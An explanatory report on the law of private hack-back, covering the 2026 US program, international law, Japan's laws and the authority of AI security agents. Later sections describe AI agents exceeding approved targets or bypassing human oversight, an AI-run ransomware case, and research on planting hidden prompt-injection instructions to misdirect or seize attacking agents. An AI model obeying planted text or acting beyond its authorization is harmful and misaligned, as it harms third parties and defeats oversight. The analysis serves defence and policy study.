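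Sharing the logs also carries risks. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum gives businesses no new protection from liability when they share information with a Participating Company, though the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect them while it remains in force. A security provider might also join the program and use its customers' data to propose operations. Neil Shah, an analyst quoted in Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, thinks it would be harmful to use data that customers share for defense to disrupt or destroy other systems.

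ComplexDiscovery suggests questions for customers to ask when they renew a contract. The hospital should ask whether its provider plans to apply to the program, whether the contract lets the provider use hospital data in a proposal, and whether the hospital would hear about it. It should also ask what the government would learn, because Participating Companies must disclose their commercial agreements to the National Coordination Center.

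The memorandum does not prevent a victim from paying a company to prepare a proposal, so a bank could buy more attention to its attackers than a small hospital could. The disclosure rule would at least let officials see who was paying, and they could consider how much harm an attacker does instead of how many proposals name him.

### Where the program stood in December 2026

In early December 2026, there was still no public sign that the program had begun operations. Its procedures were due on October 11, but the government doesn't appear to have announced that they are finished. They may be finished anyway, since the memorandum doesn't require the government to publish them. If they aren't, the directors can't approve any operation, because each one has to comply with the procedures.

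On October 15, four days after the deadline, the government was still working to fill the program's leadership posts, DiMolfetta reported. Neither the two executive directors nor any Participating Company appears to have been publicly named. After the memorandum came out, The Record asked the White House whether any company had agreed to take part but got no answer, according to ComplexDiscovery.

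The memorandum traces the National Coordination Center, which runs the program, to a January 2025 executive order on immigration enforcement. The order called for a command center to coordinate task forces against cartels, foreign gangs and smuggling networks. ComplexDiscovery points out that the words "cyber" and "computer" don't appear in the order. The center may know a good deal about criminal organizations, but the order is not evidence that it can judge a plan to disable a server.

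Responsibility at the White House was also changing. The program's first status report is due to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director around February 8, 2027. On November 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would temporarily run the national cyber director's office while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation. Two days later, the White House announced that it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The Homeland Security Council is also supposed to help write the program's procedures.

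### The Threat Disruption Center

In November the government opened a Threat Disruption Center inside the National Coordination Center to carry out Executive Order 14390. The center is separate from the August program, though both enlist companies against foreign cybercriminals. The announcement does not describe companies breaking into anyone's computer.

Federal investigators use the new center to sort victims' complaints, map criminal networks and pass information to companies. A bank can then pause a victim's payment, a hosting or domain company can take down a malicious site, and a social media company can ban a scammer's account. The companies act under their own terms of service, according to Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026), while federal agencies handle prosecutions and court-authorized seizures. Each company acts on systems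 it already controls, as the hosts did in Microsoft's and Google's botnet cases.

The center's main private partner is TRM Labs, whose software traces cryptocurrency payments. The company won a $94.66 million contract in July that runs until August 29, 2027, according to The Block's *US launches cybercrime center with TRM Labs to help trace crypto* (2026). Because the contract came before the August memorandum and covers investigative work, it doesn't show that TRM Labs is a Participating Company.

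The center could help the hospital more than the August program if investigators could quickly reach the company hosting the firm's server. But the center focuses on scams and sextortion, so a theft of medical records might not be a priority.

### The case for the program

The administration argues that foreign criminals have operated with little fear of consequences, and that the government has made too little use of private expertise. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* blames "outdated frameworks" and poor coordination for letting criminal networks thrive, and cites the more than $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cyber-enabled crime in 2025.

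That figure closely matches the FBI's total for losses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. ComplexDiscovery notes that the FBI's total isn't limited to consumer losses and includes about $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. The losses are serious whether or not they all fell on consumers, but their size isn't evidence that hacking the criminals would reduce them.

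Joshua Steinman, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that Russia and China already use private hackers on a large scale, so the program would put the United States on an equal footing. His argument supports adding capacity more than it supports the program's design, because a government that uses hackers to steal secrets or hide its own role doesn't need to protect bystanders or produce evidence for a trial.

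A better argument for the program is that it has advantages over independent hack-back. Federal officials can see intelligence that a company can't, and they can find out whether another agency is already watching a server. They have less reason than an angry victim to retaliate. Contracts also let the government vet companies beforehand and remove careless ones at an annual review. The Rabkins' earlier proposal for federally authorized security firms had similar advantages.

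### The case against it

Michael Garcia, a former official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told CyberScoop that he worried about faulty attribution, accidental strikes on foreign governments and the absence of court oversight. The memorandum partly addresses the last concern by requiring operations to have any legally necessary judicial authorization. But the law may not require such authorization for an operation against foreigners abroad. In that case, the only people reviewing the evidence might be officials of the government that wants the operation.

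A judge reviewed Microsoft's plan to seize No-IP's domains, but the seizure still went wrong because she had heard only Microsoft's side. A secret program would have the same weakness, and its victims would have more trouble finding out whom to blame. The government could reduce this risk by asking a judge to review disruptive operations in secret, as courts already do with search warrants. It could also appoint someone to argue for the owners of the machines involved. Urgent operations could go ahead and be reviewed afterward.

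Other critics object to using companies at all. Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant, compared the program to letters of marque and said these fell out of favor for good reason, given the violence they caused. The comparison is only partly fair. A privateer chose which ships to attack and lived on what he captured, whereas a Participating Company needs approval for each target, and the memorandum gives it no share of anything it seizes.

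The companies may still have a financial interest in finding targets. The memorandum doesn't say how the government will pay them. Cooper and Chertoff expect payment to be part of future contracts, because federal law generally prevents agencies from accepting free services. If companies earn a fee for each operation, they will have a reason to propose many and to overstate the evidence. A fixed fee would weaken that incentive.

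Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that participants could become targets, and that foreign governments working with criminals might escalate their attacks, including against companies outside the program. This fear is reasonable, because spammers harmed bystanders when they retaliated against Blue Security.

Some doubts are about whether the effort will work. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will "make or break" it. Jason Kikta, a former official of the military's Cyber National Mission Force, questioned whether the effort would improve security or mainly create billable work. TrickBot's operators recovered within days of losing most of their known servers, so the number of machines disabled would be a poor measure of success.

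The FBI already runs a less aggressive program, Operation Level Up, which since 2024 has contacted people whom criminals were luring into fake cryptocurrency investments. The FBI estimates that it has notified more than 8,000 victims and helped prevent over $500 million in losses, The Block reports. For many of the frauds that the White House cites, calling the victim may save more money than attacking the scammer's server, and it puts no bystander's computer at risk. However, warnings can't stop a ransomware gang.

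## What happens when the attacker's server is in another country?

When the server is in another country, that country's law determines whether entering it is a crime, and permission from the US government is no defense there. A company that breaks in on its own initiative mainly risks foreign prosecution and lawsuits. If it breaks in on the US government's instructions, the other country may also hold the United States responsible.

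### The criminal law where the server stands

The main treaty on computer crime is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention. Around 80 countries belong to it, including the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not Russia or China. Article 2 requires each member to criminalize intentional access "without right" to any part of a computer system. A member may limit the offense, for instance to intruders who get past a security measure. It may also recognize defenses such as necessity, but its own legislature and courts decide that, not the intruder's government.

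Germany's law against unauthorized access is narrower than Britain's. Section 202a of the German criminal code, which Rosenzweig and colleagues quote, applies to someone who circumvents a protection and obtains data "not intended for him," with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offense by making a computer perform any function in order to get access he knows is unauthorized, even if he fails. The Act applies to someone abroad if the target computer is in Britain.

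Suppose the small firm that received the hospital's records is in Germany. If the hospital's provider guesses a password and reads the server's logs, it has obtained protected data that the firm never meant it to see. The hospital could adapt Stewart Baker's argument and say that its own patient records were always intended for the hospital. That might help with the records, but not with the logs or anything else the provider opened.

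The firm's consent would normally solve the problem in both countries, since access with the owner's permission isn't "without right." The provider would still have to comply with German privacy law if the server held other people's data.

### The risk is greater in friendly countries

Rosenzweig and colleagues point out that an American who hacks back faces more legal risk from an ally than from an adversary. The United States won't extradite an American to China, but it might well grant a proper request from Germany or Japan. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and the provider's break-in would meet that requirement because the CFAA also forbids it. Rosenzweig and colleagues also mention anecdotal reports that German companies use active techniques despite the ban, so enforcement may be patchy.

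A Participating Company in the 2026 program would face less risk of extradition. It could argue that the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement made its conduct lawful in the United States, and American officials would be very unlikely to extradite someone for following written directions they had issued. But its contract would give it no immunity abroad, as Cooley notes, so its employees could be arrested when they traveled, and local courts could reach its foreign offices and bank accounts.

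In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said that participants in the program are "buying a lot of risk without much protection." Jen Ellis, a security consultant on the same panel, thought large companies might subcontract the work to firms that don't operate internationally, though it isn't clear that the program would allow this. A foreign court would find little to seize from such a firm, so the owner of a wrongly crashed server would struggle to collect a judgment.

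The UK Supreme Court held in *Kingdom of Bahrain v. Shehabi* that foreign states have no immunity from tort claims for hacking individuals in the United Kingdom, according to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026). The decision as reported concerns individuals, so it may not help a business that sues. But it weakens the case of a contractor that hoped to rely on the US government's immunity in a British court.

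It is safer to let local authorities act, as foreign partners did in some of the botnet takedowns that Cooper and Chertoff describe. To support this, the Budapest Convention requires members to staff a network of contact points around the clock. The FBI could use it to ask Germany to preserve the server's logs before anyone deletes them.

### Sovereignty

International law requires states to respect each other's sovereignty, which is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Schmitt and Watts, two specialists in the law of cyber operations, write that public international law still primarily governs relations between states, even where private companies are involved. If the provider breaks into the German server on its own, it commits a crime but probably doesn't violate Germany's sovereignty. If the FBI did this without Germany's consent, Germany could complain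 that the United States had violated its sovereignty.

Governments disagree about how serious an intrusion has to be to violate international law. In ITPro's *Counting the consequences of cyber attacks*, Michael Schmitt treats injury and physical damage as clear violations, but leaves open whether dormant malware or large-scale spying would count. France said in 2019 that any unauthorized penetration of French systems by a state may breach its sovereignty. A year earlier, Britain's attorney general had said he could find no specific rule against such intrusions beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Reading the firm's logs might therefore be a violation on the French view, but almost certainly not on the British one.

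### Why a victim can't take countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is allowed because it responds to another state's earlier breach. According to Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, the purpose of a countermeasure is to make the offending state stop, restore what it disturbed and repair the harm. The response must be proportionate and can't involve force. It needn't resemble the original breach, so a state might freeze assets or disable the servers behind an attack.

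Countermeasures are the closest thing in international law to a right to hack back. Under the articles on state responsibility drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, only an injured state may take them, and only against a state that is responsible for the wrong, a rule quoted by Eichensehr (2019) in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*. The hospital isn't a state, so it can't take countermeasures. If the thief is an ordinary criminal, no state is responsible for the theft itself, so the US government couldn't take countermeasures for it either.

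A government may occasionally plead necessity instead, which doesn't require it to prove that another state was behind the attack. According to Chatham House, there must be a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest of the state and no other way to protect that interest, and the response must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. An attack that was shutting down emergency care across a country might qualify, but the theft of one hospital's records wouldn't.

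Supporters of hack-back sometimes compare hackers to pirates. Rosenzweig and colleagues examine the comparison and find that it gives private defenders little support. Coast Guard guidance from 2009 lets a ship's master use nonlethal force to protect cargo, but he is defending his own vessel, much as a company defends its own network. Only states may chase the pirates, and they must stop when the fleeing ship enters the territorial waters of its own or a third country. A server is nearly always on some state's territory, so there is no equivalent of the high seas where a chase could begin.

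### When does a state answer for private hackers?

The Commission's articles make a state responsible for private conduct only where its connection with the hackers is close.

| The state's connection with the hackers | Does it answer for what they do? |
|---|---|
| They belong to a state body, such as the police | Yes (Article 4) |
| Its law gives them public powers | Yes, when they act in that capacity (Article 5) |
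| It instructs, directs or controls them | Yes (Article 8) |
| It later acknowledges and adopts their conduct as its own | Yes (Article 11) |
| It tolerates or mildly encourages them | No |

In a 2021 statement collected by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center, Brazil accepts that these rules of attribution apply to cyber operations. The hard cases usually fall under Article 8. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control," and Chatham House says that funding a group or suggesting targets isn't enough.

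A state that tolerates hackers may still breach a separate duty, called due diligence, not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. Most states that have published a position consider this duty binding in cyberspace, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand don't regard it as customary international law. If Congress legalized private hack-back and American companies damaged German servers, Germany could accuse the United States of neglecting the duty, and the US government would deny that the duty exists.

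### From the 2017 bill to the 2026 program

Eichensehr, a law professor, argued that the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act could have made the United States more directly responsible for companies' hacking. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice had said that a state has enough control over others to be responsible for their acts if it gives instructions "in respect of each operation." Eichensehr thought the FBI's case-by-case review of companies' plans met that standard. An injured country could then take countermeasures against the United States, perhaps by hacking government computers or suspending a treaty commitment.

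She probably overstated how much control the FBI would have had. The review was voluntary, and the bill did not require companies to accept the bureau's suggestions. A bill summary suggested that the FBI might be able to veto some operations, but a veto would not have let it direct the ones that went ahead.

Her argument fits the 2026 program much better, because the White House memorandum requires federal direction of each operation. Chatham House cites hiring a cybersecurity company to install malware as an example of conduct that Article 8 covers. The US government would struggle to deny responsibility for an operation it had approved in writing. The companies' exemption from the CFAA also depends on federal control, so loosening that control to avoid blame abroad would weaken their protection under US law.

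Responsibility also requires a breach of international law. Under the memorandum, the program must comply with the country's international obligations, but the specific ban on approving operations likely to amount to a use of force wouldn't cover a much smaller intrusion that a country like France considers a violation of its sovereignty.

The outcome is less certain if a company goes too far. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the acts of bodies and companies exercising its public powers, even when they disobey instructions. That rule doesn't extend to contractors who fall only under Article 8. If Participating Companies count as exercising public powers, a company whose employee followed a link to an unapproved second server could lose its immunity at home, while the United States would still be responsible abroad for what the employee did.

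### Japan keeps the power with the state

Japan passed two active cyber defense laws in May 2025 that assign the task of entering attackers' servers to the police and the Self-Defense Forces. Private companies report attacks and share information, but the laws don't allow them to hack.

The second law adds an article to the statute on police powers. The head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary skills. According to the outline of the bill by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, these officers may act when they find traffic that attackers are using or appear to be using, and serious harm to life, body or property is likely without urgent action. They may order whoever runs the computer to take protective measures, or take those measures themselves. The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, have matching powers. Jiji Press's *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始* (2026) reports that the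 police will handle most attacks and the military will join them in grave national security cases.

The Japan Active Cyber Defense Oversight Commission, an independent body led by a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, reviews the operations. The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* says the commission gives final permission for an operation, while Jiji Press's *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program* (2026) says it judges whether the government acted appropriately. Both descriptions are partly right, because the law requires approval beforehand but lets officers act first and notify the commission afterward if there is no time to get it.

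The laws take effect in stages. The earliest date below comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity governance provisions of Act on Development of Related Laws*, and the last comes from Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Provisions on the government's own cybersecurity organization |
| April 1, 2026 | The oversight commission |
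| October 1, 2026 | Powers to enter and disable servers; reporting duties for infrastructure operators |
| November 23, 2027 | Powers to collect and act on communications data |

The government therefore has the power to disable servers a year before it gets its main new means of finding them. Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* reports that the monitoring is sensitive because it would partly restrict a constitutional right to secrecy of communications.

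Many of the servers will be abroad. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (2025) reports that 99.4 percent of the attack-related traffic police observed in 2024 came from foreign internet addresses, though an address shows only the last machine in the chain. In its guidelines for these operations, Japan's National Security Council (2025) expects officers to act against computers both in Japan and abroad. The police must consult the foreign minister before acting against a computer abroad.

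Japanese law, like American law, can't authorize entry to a server in Germany. Japan would need Germany's consent or a justification under international law, and Japan has endorsed both countermeasures and necessity as justifications in cyberspace. Under its system, Japan is clearly responsible for any entry because state officers carry it out. An outside body also checks the evidence, whereas the August memorandum doesn't create such a body.

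### The Paris Call

In 2018, President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a voluntary declaration of nine principles. The eighth is to prevent companies and other private actors from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors." About 80 states support the declaration, including Japan, Germany, Britain and, since 2021, the United States, but Russia and China have not joined. More than 700 companies also support it, including Microsoft and Google.

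The declaration isn't law, but it shows that private hack-back has little official support even among U.S. allies. Graves's bill would have conflicted with it. The August program arguably doesn't conflict with it, since a Participating Company acts for a government, but the declaration's wording would still cover an operation that officials approved mainly to serve a paying client.

### Do states that shelter attackers lose the right to object?

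Some supporters of offensive action object to applying these rules where a government protects the criminals. According to Chatham House, Russia tolerates much of the cybercrime committed from its territory and shows no sign of investigating it. It seems perverse for such a government to invoke its sovereignty when someone shuts the criminals' servers down. In *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, Uren (2026) adds a practical argument. He doubts that any government will complain about the hacking of criminals in its country, and he considers fears of escalation overblown, since even WannaCry and NotPetya, the most damaging computer worms to date, caused no significant problems for the governments behind them.

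Uren may be right about how most governments would react, but his examples are less reassuring for the people who would do the work. In 2020 the United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya. Russia could likewise indict an American company's employees. Uren's answer is good operational security, which fails if someone makes a mistake.

The legal version of the argument has some support. France and Switzerland accept that a state may take countermeasures when another state fails in its duty of due diligence, and some scholars would let the injured state aim them directly at the criminals. The United States would have difficulty making this argument because it denies that the duty is binding. It would first have to accept the duty, including for hackers on American soil.

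A state that fails to stop hackers isn't always sheltering them. Due diligence requires a reasonable effort, and a poor country may lack the investigators to make one. Before relying on another state's failure, a government should tell that state about the server and give it a chance to act. Breaking in to find proof of state involvement is risky because a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. CCDCOE's *State investigates and responds to cyber operations against private actors* examines an invented case in which a state gets no cooperation and enters a foreign network without consent. Only then does it discover that military personnel took part in some of the attacks. If it had found only criminals, it might itself have broken international law.

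When a state loses its right to object, the injured government may act, but the victim still may not, and third countries keep their rights. If a thief in Russia sends the hospital's records through the German firm's server, Russia's conduct does not justify overriding German law. Germany has not sheltered the thief, and its police might help if asked.

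## What authority can a client give an AI security agent?

A client can give an AI security agent permission to do only what the client itself may do. A hospital, for example, can let the agent into its own systems, and into a supplier's systems if the supplier agrees. It can't authorize the agent to enter an outsider's system, just as the US government can't make breaking into a German server lawful in Germany.

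Permission usually reaches the agent in several steps. The hospital signs a contract with its security provider, the provider sets up the agent, and the agent may hand parts of a task to other programs. Each can narrow the permission it received but cannot widen it. If the hospital lets the provider change any of its machines, the provider may still limit the agent to reading logs.

The hospital may have less authority than its staff think. It might rent storage from a cloud company, lease scanners whose manufacturer controls the software, and let doctors read email on their own phones. The cloud company, the manufacturer and the doctors each have a say in what an agent may do to those systems.

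Older security-testing tools were easier to authorize. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that people could list everything such a tool might do, and that its settings limited its targets. An agent built on a language model chooses its actions as it goes, and its choices are hard to explain even afterward. The client should therefore specify which actions it permits on each machine, as well as which addresses it permits, and the provider should build those limits into the software.

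Having a person approve each step doesn't create authority either. Happe and colleagues describe human approval as a way for well-meaning operators to prevent accidents, and note that anyone can approve an attack on someone who hasn't consented. If an analyst at the provider approves the agent's entry into the small firm's server, the firm still hasn't consented.

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

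A client can also be wrong about what it controls. Iowa's state court administration hired the company Coalfire to test courthouse security. Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the Dallas County courthouse, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed deputies a letter of authorization, but the sheriff arrived and had them arrested. State courts used the building, but the county owned it, and the sheriff said the state had no power to authorize a break-in.

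Prosecutors charged the two men with burglary and possession of burglary tools, reduced the charges to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The settlement vindicated them in practice but left open whether the state could authorize entry to a county building.

State officials also said after the arrests that they hadn't expected the testers' work to include forced entry. So even if the state had the power to authorize a break-in, it disputed that it had done so. A good authorization therefore names both the owner of each system and the methods that owner accepts.

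A hospital that shares a data center with a university could put its provider in a similar position. The testers could at least stop and show the deputies their letter, but an agent that entered the university's server by mistake would look to the university like any other intruder.

### Does a user's permission let an AI agent into a company's website?

The leading case on AI agents and the CFAA concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity that includes an optional AI assistant. A customer can ask the assistant to find a product on Amazon, and it works inside the customer's own account. It takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

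Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after the browser's launch that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome. Perplexity chose not to have the browser send websites a label showing that an AI agent was active, which Amazon could have used to block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025.

On March 9, 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon," and ordered it to stop. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that 2016 case, Facebook users had let Power Ventures send messages through their accounts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable because it continued after Facebook told it to stop.

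On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted Chesney's order. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, wrote for the panel that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Perplexity's browser runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but never contact Amazon's servers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" enters a computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The assistant is neither, so Smith treated it as a tool and the customer as the one who gained access.

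He added that courts should resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. Amazon's reading could also have made its customers accomplices to a federal crime for using a shopping assistant. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

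The ruling is narrow. The panel decided that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whether a customer's permission could override Amazon's refusal. *Power Ventures* still stands, although Smith noted that the court in that case had assumed access without discussing it. He limited the decision to the evidence before the panel and left open whether a company with more control over its agent might access computers through it. He also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

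### The case after August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Around the same time, Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions they had agreed to as customers.

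Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended case. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on December 1 that the judge had dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Both developments fit the August ruling. Employees are people, so the court can ask whether they gained access themselves. The iPhone and iPad claims could succeed where the earlier ones failed if the assistant works differently on those devices, with Perplexity's machines contacting Amazon directly.

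None of this helps the hospital's provider justify entering the firm's server. Amazon's customers had accounts on the site they were visiting, but nobody at the hospital or the provider has permission to use the firm's server. A security agent may also run on the provider's computers and connect to its targets from there. The provider then couldn't argue, as Perplexity did, that its machines never connected to the other party's.

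The case matters more for the hospital's dealings with suppliers. Suppose the hospital lets its agent log in to a billing company's website with the hospital's account, and the company objects to AI agents. On facts like Comet's, the company would struggle to sue the agent's developer under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but it could close the account or sue the hospital for breaking its terms. The hospital should therefore ask suppliers for permission that mentions AI agents, because a supplier may have expected only people to use the passwords it gave customers.

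### The compromised machine on the client's own network

An agent can leave the client's systems while following its instructions. Raghavan and colleagues imagine a scenario in which an attacker has taken over a switch or server inside the victim's own network, and an agent with preapproved countermeasures treats that machine as one more system to query.

The switch still belongs to the victim, so Raghavan and colleagues see little legal risk in acting on it. The legal risk grows if the agent follows the attacker's connection from the switch to someone else's computer.

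This can happen easily if the provider defines the agent's scope as everything it can reach from the hospital's network. An attacker can widen that scope, for example by opening a tunnel to a server abroad, without changing who owns the server. The provider should instead give the agent a list of machines that the hospital owns or has permission to manage, and make it stop when it finds a machine that isn't on the list. The list will sometimes be out of date, so the agent will sometimes stop at one of the hospital's own computers. That delay could be harmful during an attack, but a person at the hospital can quickly confirm who owns the machine.

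Raghavan and colleagues apply the same boundary to malware research. A company could use Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, to look for flaws in a piece of ransomware. The company could exploit those flaws to clean its own machines, but not to attack the criminals' command-and-control servers.

### Who intended the break-in?

The CFAA's main offenses apply only to someone who acts "intentionally" or "knowingly." If an AI agent is a tool, a court has to find that state of mind in a person, who may not have known what the agent was doing at the time. Perplexity argued that its assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs it to do. That argument is easier to apply when a customer asks for a particular product than when the only instruction was to protect a network. The Ninth Circuit decided Perplexity's case on access and didn't address intent.

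If the hospital's agent entered the small firm's server and read its logs, the provider's criminal liability would probably depend on what the provider's staff had done beforehand.

If an analyst told the agent to enter the server, the entry was plainly intentional. It would probably also be intentional if the provider had set the agent to enter any machine that received stolen records. Although nobody picked out the firm's server, the provider chose to enter machines of that description, and the statute refers to "a computer" without specifying that the defendant must be able to name it.

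The case is harder if the provider saw the agent break into outsiders' machines during tests and then gave it a general instruction to stop thefts. Criminal law often treats people as knowing that something will happen if they are practically certain of it. Courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A prosecutor could use either rule to prove knowledge, but it is less clear that knowing what an agent might do amounts to intentionally entering the firm's server.

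If the provider had forbidden the agent to touch outsiders' systems, tested the restriction and had no reason to expect a breach, the provider probably committed no CFAA offense. Carelessness isn't enough, because even the offense of recklessly causing damage requires an intentional entry. But the provider's position would change once an analyst noticed the agent on an outsider's server. If the analyst let it keep reading, a person would have chosen the entry from then on.

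The firm could have no remedy under the CFAA, because it can sue only if the same provisions were violated. It would then have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and show that the provider hadn't taken reasonable care. Smith expressly left open whether a company could face tort claims for what its agent did. Negligence suits would matter here, because a test based only on intent would reward companies for knowing as little as possible about their agents.

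### Provider, developer and client

The provider is the most obvious defendant in the hospital's case because it deploys and operates the agent. It chose the product, set its permissions and could have switched it off. It also has the best chance of preventing a mistake.

The Perplexity ruling improved the developer's position. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reads the decision as suggesting that a developer isn't automatically responsible for an agent's activity, even if it built the agent and sends instructions that help it finish a task. But Mondaq also notes that the nature and degree of a company's control may affect how courts assign responsibility. A developer that sells software and has no further contact with it has little control, while one that runs the agent on its own servers, updates its instructions daily and chooses its countermeasures might look more like an operator. A developer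 could also face a tort claim if, for example, it shipped a product with permission to attack outside machines enabled by default.

The hospital would be most exposed if its managers had requested or approved the break-in. A client that had only hired a reputable provider would have a good defense to a criminal charge, although the firm might still sue it. The contract could require the provider to cover the hospital's losses, but it wouldn't bind the firm, which never signed it, or protect a manager from prosecution.

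Raghavan and colleagues think an agent's unauthorized actions could make whoever runs the network, whoever wrote the software and whoever deployed it liable at once. Happe and colleagues find moral responsibility similarly spread out, and add the makers of the underlying language model and of the software that connects it to hacking tools. When responsibility is spread this widely, each company can blame another, and the firm whose server the agent reached may have trouble getting the records that would show whose decision led it there. The provider should log the agent's instructions and actions so that someone can reconstruct what happened.

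### Agents in the federal program

A Participating Company has more authority than the hospital's provider, but only within the written approval for each operation. Mondaq lists four limits that an AI agent could exceed: the approved targets, methods, duration and effects. The agent might reach a second server, delete files when officials had approved only copying them, keep collecting data after the operation should have ended, or slow down other customers' websites on a shared machine.

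Cooper and Chertoff warn that agents that bypass their operating limits or human oversight "would, by definition, operate outside government supervision." A company whose agents did this would probably lose both the CFAA's exemption for law enforcement and its immunity from tort suits, because both depend on the government's direction. They add that no doctrine gives contractors immunity from federal criminal charges, so a company that wanted such protection would have to get it from the government by contract or a separate letter.

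If an agent acted outside the company's control, the company might still lack the intent required for a CFAA conviction. It would be more exposed to civil liability, because it would have lost its immunity and a plaintiff could argue that it had been negligent.

The company must also stop an operation that goes beyond its approval. An agent can take many steps before a person notices the first wrong one, so the company needs automatic limits on targets and time as well as a person monitoring the agent. Officials could require both in the written approval. They could also refuse to approve agents for operations where one mistaken command might do serious harm.

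### Planted text that misdirects an attacker's agent

Attackers use AI agents too. Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, a case from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. Such an agent reads whatever its target sends back and may mistake text in the response for instructions. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. Defenders usually worry about it, but they can also use it against an attacker's agent.

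Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built Mantis, a defensive system that runs decoy services that look easy to break into. When an attacking agent attacks one, Mantis puts instructions in its replies, in a form that a human watching the screen is unlikely to notice. One version wastes the agent's time and money by sending it through an endless set of fake folders. Another tries to make the agent open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. The researchers reported that Mantis worked more than 95 percent of the time in their experiments.

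*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) later studied a wider range of techniques for hiding valuable information from attacking agents, luring them to decoys and trapping them. Results against the models of 2024 and 2025 may not hold for newer ones, because developers train models to ignore planted instructions and attackers can filter what their agents read. But planting such instructions takes little effort, and a defender loses little if an agent ignores them.

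Whether planted text is a decoy or a break-in depends on what it causes on the attacker's machine. If the attacker's agent only opens fake folders on the hospital's server, the hospital has done nothing to anyone else's computer. Text that gets the agent to report its own address is closer to a beacon, and the law on it is just as unsettled. If the text makes the agent open a connection and the provider uses it to look around the attacker's machine, the provider has entered that machine. Text that makes the agent erase its own disk would probably be a damage offense. The CFAA covers sending "information" or a "command" as well as a program, so it would matter little that the hospital wrote English instead of code.

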